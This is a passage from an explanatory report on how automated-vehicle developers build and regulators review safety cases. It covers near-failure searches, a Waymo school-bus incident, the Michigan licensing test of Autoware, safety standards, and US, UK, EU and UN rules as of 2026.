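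A search that could make a child emerge from the queue would quickly find such a collision. The tester might then discard it as unavoidable, because braking once the child is visible comes too late. But by Waymo's figures, the vehicle slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, so a vehicle that began braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped in time. The decisive choice may therefore have been how fast to pass the queue, before the child was visible. Waymo's comparison doesn't settle this if its model driver also starts at 17 mph, since an attentive person might have been driving more slowly.

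Near-failure analysis would have more trouble finding the failure described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), in which a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the vehicle first stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on, then drove on after the assistant wrongly answered no. There was no crash, and a vehicle can pass a bus illegally without coming close to anyone. A search would find this failure only if the tester counted the violation itself as a failure state and simulated the remote staff's mistakes as well as the software's.

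Waymo had already updated its software to stop school bus safety violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was fully deployed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

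## How the analyses enter the safety argument before deployment

Before releasing an autonomous vehicle, its developer has to combine simulated crashes, estimated crash rates and proofs about braking into a *safety case*, an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, describes a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, "The car crashes in at most 1 in 10,000 tight cut-ins" is a claim, and results from simulated cut-ins are evidence for it. For the argument, the developer has to explain why those results should hold on the road.

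### A safety case for the cut-in

Suppose a developer wants to release a car for dry, divided highways at up to 25 m/s. The hazard is that the car hits a vehicle traveling at 20 m/s that cuts in 15 m ahead. The developer claims that such cut-ins will cause at most 0.1 crashes per million miles, about a twentieth of the total crash rate that Feng and colleagues give for human drivers.

Two made-up numbers support this claim. In recorded highway driving, a cut-in this tight happens once per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times in a million miles. Importance sampling gives a crash probability of 1 in 20,000 per cut-in, assuming, as before, that 1 driver in 10,000 makes an emergency stop and half of these stops end in a crash. Multiplying the two gives 0.05 crashes per million miles, which is half the limit. The other half has to cover every other cause, such as a sensor that overestimates the gap.

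| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would overturn it after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins this tight happen at most once per 1,000 miles | Recordings of highway traffic | People cut in on this car no more often than on the drivers recorded | A higher rate in the fleet's logs |
| At most 1 in 10,000 ends in a crash | Importance sampling | 1 driver in 10,000 makes an emergency stop | More emergency stops than assumed |
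| The repairs work on the failures found so far | Tests on held-back failures and a new search | The search can produce the errors that real sensors make | A near miss with an error the search never produced |
| The car starts braking within 0.5 s, at 2 m/s² or more, until it has a safe distance | Proof for the safety filter and brake tests on a track | The car measures gap and speed correctly | One logged cut-in in which it braked later or less |

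The bound in the last row prevents a crash if the other driver holds 20 m/s, but not if that driver makes an emergency stop. The safety case therefore needs a probability for emergency stops, which only the second row supplies. The search in the third row finds specific faults for the developer to repair but does not produce a crash rate. Time to collision does not directly support any of the claims, but it helps select logged cut-ins for an engineer to review.

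The assumption about emergency stops is the weakest part of the argument. With the less favourable figures used earlier (twice as many emergency stops, three quarters of them ending in a crash), the rate rises to 0.15 crashes per million miles. The top claim is then false, even though the simulation results have not changed.

Monitoring would take a long time to reveal this. In 100 million miles, the fleet would meet 100,000 such cut-ins and about ten emergency stops. If the developer set an alarm at 16 stops, it would have an 84% chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take a year to cover that distance, carrying passengers throughout. A fault in the braking bound could show up in the first week, because every tight cut-in tests it.

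### What the standards ask

Three published standards shape most safety cases for automated driving. ISO 21448, issued by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera or software wrongly predicts that a driver will keep going. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

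A search for failures moves scenarios from unknown to known, but it cannot show how many remain unknown. The developer therefore also needs tests that don't start from a list of expected failures, such as long drives in realistic simulated traffic.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets out a process for choosing and running test scenarios. It groups the sources of difficulty into traffic, perception and vehicle control. For the cut-in, these could be a driver who brakes on entering the lane, spray that hides the car from the sensors, and a wet road that lengthens the stopping distance.

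UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case itself. Philip Koopman, whose work on safe following distances was discussed earlier, led its drafting. The standard lists topics that the case has to address and requires an independent assessment. An assessor would ask whether the developer had justified the 1 in 10,000 figure for emergency stops. The standard prescribes no particular tests and sets no maximum crash rate, so it does not determine whether 0.1 crashes per million miles is low enough.

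Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan consider these standards necessary but too focused on the vehicle. They want assessors to estimate an overall crash rate and to measure how the vehicle affects surrounding traffic, for instance whether its hard braking causes the driver behind to crash. The criticism applies less to UL 4600 than to the other standards, because a safety case can include any claim the developer can support, including claims about surrounding traffic.

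### Hazard analysis for a learned policy

Developers must list the hazards for the safety case before they can test for them. Analysts can use *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, to find how poor control, as well as broken parts, could cause accidents. An analyst states the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of what controls what, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. In the cut-in, the car might fail to brake, brake for a car that isn't there, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analyst then identifies what could cause each of these and writes requirements to prevent it.

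The diagram is difficult to draw for a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions, because no separate part of it decides when to brake. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) instead divides the task into phases and tests the trained policy in each one under varying conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delay. The weaknesses lead either to limits on where the vehicle may operate or to changes in training, after which the analysis starts again.

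The demonstration of the method used a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone flew the phase where it has to avoid a tree 20 times at each wind speed.

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to evasive actions that were too weak or too strong. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, among obstacles like those in training. This conclusion is bold because it rests on 20 flights with one failure, a result consistent with a true failure rate above 20%. Even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m. The researchers counted those flights as successes, although the analysis had listed this violation as a hazard.

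The researchers added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed. They also acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every hazard. For a car, the method would probably be most useful for deciding which disturbances a search should be able to produce. An analyst who listed "brakes for a car that isn't there" as a possible failure would notice that a simulator that only shifts the positions of real cars could never cause it.

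### The Michigan licensing test

Liu and colleagues propose that an outside body test vehicles in two stages. The first, the "driver licensing test," covers 14 common scenarios, and the second estimates a crash rate. They tried both stages on Autoware for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain.

The licensing test grades each case by the least braking needed to avoid a collision. Each cut-in case combines a gap and a relative speed, which together determine this minimum. The researchers took 11,701 examples of cut-ins from a public collection of driving data and compared the minimum braking with how hard human drivers brake in cut-ins.

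| Risk level | Share of human drivers who braked at least that hard |
|---|---|
| Trivial | More than 80% |
| Low | 10–80% |
| Medium | 1–10% |
| High | Less than 1% |
| Infeasible | None |

The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples the high-risk ones most densely. The car attempts each case three times. A collision in any attempt fails the case, one failed case fails the scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test.

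| Scenario | Cases | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Car drifts out of its lane, same direction | 46 | 7 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Other car turns left across the path | 57 | 21 |
| Autoware turns left | 53 | 0 |
| Other car turns right into the path | 72 | 39 |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 11 |
| Pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk | 33 | 26 |
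| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Other car enters a roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| Vehicle stopped partly in the road | 84 | 0 |
| Traffic light | 40 | 0 |

Autoware failed 224 of the 723 cases. The paper's results table shows that it passed six scenarios and failed eight. The abstract also gives six passes, but the introduction gives eight.

Many of the failures look repairable. In one left-turn case, Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid the other car. It reacted within a second but never braked harder than 3 m/s². In another, Autoware was 14.7 m from a pedestrian, which the researchers rated as low risk, but it braked late and at no more than 2.5 m/s². Autoware also reacted slowly in some scenarios it passed. At the crosswalk, it took 1.31 seconds on average to react, longer than 75% of human drivers need.

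The pass mark is strict enough that, with three attempts at each of 723 cases, a car that crashes on average once in 2,000 attempts would fail about two thirds of the time. But the other vehicles in the test hold a constant speed and never react. At constant speed, the cut-in at 15 m needs only 0.83 m/s² of braking, so it would probably rank among the easy cases. It becomes dangerous when the other driver brakes after entering the lane, which never happens in the test.

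### A crash rate a thousand times the human one

In the second stage, Autoware drove laps of the simulated Mcity test track, and the researchers used importance sampling to estimate its crash rate at 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan's records. The test took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of running time on cloud computers. Autoware had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions.

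Even if unrealistic traffic had inflated this rate tenfold, Autoware would still crash 100 times as often as a human driver, so the conclusion that it is not ready for release is much more certain than the rate itself. The researchers also did not need importance sampling to measure such a high rate. Ordinary simulated traffic would have produced 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within 30%. Importance sampling becomes essential for vehicles about as safe as human drivers, and for those vehicles a twofold error in the traffic model could decide the result.

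The crash rate also leaves out laps in which the car got stuck. A car that got stuck and blocked every roundabout could therefore have a low crash rate, so an assessor would need to report those laps separately.

The tests on the physical track were much smaller. The ten cases that the Tesla passed covered only two of the 14 scenarios. In one lap among virtual traffic, the real car running Autoware had a green light and braked, but still hit a virtual car that ran a red light. Liu and colleagues present these tests as a demonstration that their method works with real vehicles, not as an assessment of either car. They also note that Autoware may perform worse than commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate should not be used to estimate theirs.

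### What developers publish

Companies describe how they decide to release a vehicle but disclose little of the evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) divides the question of readiness into hardware, driving behaviour and operations. Waymo combines simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, and its safety leaders weigh the results before approving a release, rather than relying on a single crash rate.

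Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, publishes the outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Supporting claims cover normal driving, faults, foreseeable misuse, improvement over time and the company's trustworthiness. Aurora said it had completed the case before it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025.

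Outlines like these show which questions a company asked, but an outsider would need the thresholds, the traffic model and the failures it did not fix to judge the answers. Liu and colleagues complain that published accounts of behaviour testing are limited and that the details are often inaccessible.

### The law in late 2026

Rules differ mainly in whether an authority has to agree before the vehicle goes into service.

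| Where | What the developer has to show | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | That the vehicle meets general equipment standards | Nobody in advance, since the manufacturer certifies this itself |
| California | That it has tested the vehicle and is satisfied that it is safe | State motor vehicle department, for a permit |
| United Kingdom, once its 2024 act is fully in force | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary |
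| European Union | That the system meets EU technical rules and the company manages safety properly | A national approval authority |
| Countries applying the new UN regulation | A safety case and an audited safety management system | A national approval authority |

In May 2026, Inside Global Tech noted that no US federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are released, through crash reports and recalls. It asked for approval to extend its crash-reporting rule for three years, in a version it says reduces the burden on companies and focuses on safety-critical information.

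Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. At the same time, it is loosening rules written for human drivers. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026), the agency's head says it will "absolutely" consider dropping steering wheels too. A car that nobody drives has little use for these controls, but removing them also removes a way for a person to intervene, so the safety case has to show that the software can handle every situation alone or stop safely.

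Two bills in Congress would go further. One, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard for driverless trucks. Manufacturers would have to show through a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* lists what the case must contain, including a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan and evidence that the truck recognises school buses and emergency vehicles. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. The full House had not yet voted, despite the article's title.

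The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal standards for automated vehicles by September 2027. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that it would bar states from prohibiting automated vehicles "in whole or in part" and from demanding crash data that companies already send to a federal database.

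States now decide much of what happens before deployment. Some require testing and permits, while others forbid driving without a person on board, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Under its 2018 deployment rules, which the state began revising in 2025, the manufacturer certifies that it has tested the vehicle and considers it safe. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The SELF DRIVE Act could override at least part of this system.

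In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. A named company is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

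Approval authorities in the European Union have been able to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only in small series. They audit the manufacturer's safety management and check its evidence with tests. In a legislative proposal, the European Commission (2025) explains that UN vehicle regulations can also become part of this system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

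On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data, report on performance after release and prove that their simulators are credible (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

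The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, one member's authority approves a vehicle and the other countries applying the regulation accept that approval. The United States, China and Canada belong to a 1998 agreement, under which each country decides how to put the rules into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that a country that cannot adopt such rules is expected to explain why in writing.

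UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the working group that drafted them gave the date as January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

### Who should check the case

Under the 1958 agreement, an authority reviews the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. The American truck bill keeps self-certification, so the manufacturer would use its own safety case to certify compliance with the standard. Both systems leave most of the testing to the developer.

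A practical argument for self-certification is that the developer knows its software best, while a regulator has to hire people who can assess it. The developer may also update the software every few weeks, so an approval that took months would delay repairs as well as new features.

Self-certification works well for brakes because a regulator can buy a car, measure its stopping distance and catch a false claim. A safety case is harder to check this way. A regulator could watch the car handle a thousand cut-ins without learning whether 1 driver in 10,000 or 1 in 5,000 makes an emergency stop. A developer under pressure to release also has little reason to question a search that found no failures, even if it found none because it was poorly tuned.

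Liu and colleagues argue for outside tests that treat the vehicle as a closed box, so a company doesn't have to reveal how its software works. The Autoware results show that such tests can expose serious faults. But developers could tune the car to a fixed list of 14 scenarios. The researchers think random traffic is harder to tune for, because the other cars start and behave differently on each lap. Neither kind of test would replace a review of the safety case, since a vehicle can pass both and still have a fault that the simulator cannot trigger.

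The UN rules rely mainly on review. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a meeting report in which Japan's representative says that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This approach leaves room for new technology, but the result depends on how well each authority can question the evidence. An authority could start by rerunning the developer's crash estimate with a traffic model of its own choice. If the estimate changed a great deal, the claimed rate would depend on assumptions the developer chose.

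### How safe is safe enough

The UN rules require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The truck bill uses a human-driven vehicle as the comparison, so the same vehicle could meet one standard and fail the other.

Suppose drunk, distracted or reckless drivers account for a tenth of all miles and half of all crashes, and the average is Michigan's 3.00 crashes per million miles. The remaining drivers then have 1.5 crashes in 0.9 million miles, or 1.67 per million. A vehicle with 2.5 crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Releasing it could reduce crashes if it replaced average drivers, but would increase them if careful drivers were the first to switch.

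The average human crash rate is also disputed. Feng and colleagues use 1.9 crashes per million miles for the United States, and the same vehicle would crash more often than that. Part of the difference between estimates may come from where people drive, so a developer should compare its vehicle with human drivers on the same kinds of road. It also has to count crashes in the same way for both, since police records miss many minor crashes that an automated vehicle would log.

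A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, with no approach presumed better than another. One manufacturer might use a model of an attentive driver's reactions and another might use crash statistics for sober drivers, so a system that passes under one method could fail under the other. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, calls the demands on driving skill modest. The chair of the UN working group told AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety".

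An average crash rate can also hide who bears the risk. A vehicle that halved crashes between cars but doubled the number of pedestrians it hit could have a lower total crash rate and still kill more people. The UN requirement that the vehicle pose no unreasonable risk could rule this out, but somebody has to decide which risks are unreasonable. Developers could make that decision easier to check by stating separate risk limits for pedestrians, passengers and people in other cars before they run the tests, so that they can't adjust the limits to fit the results.
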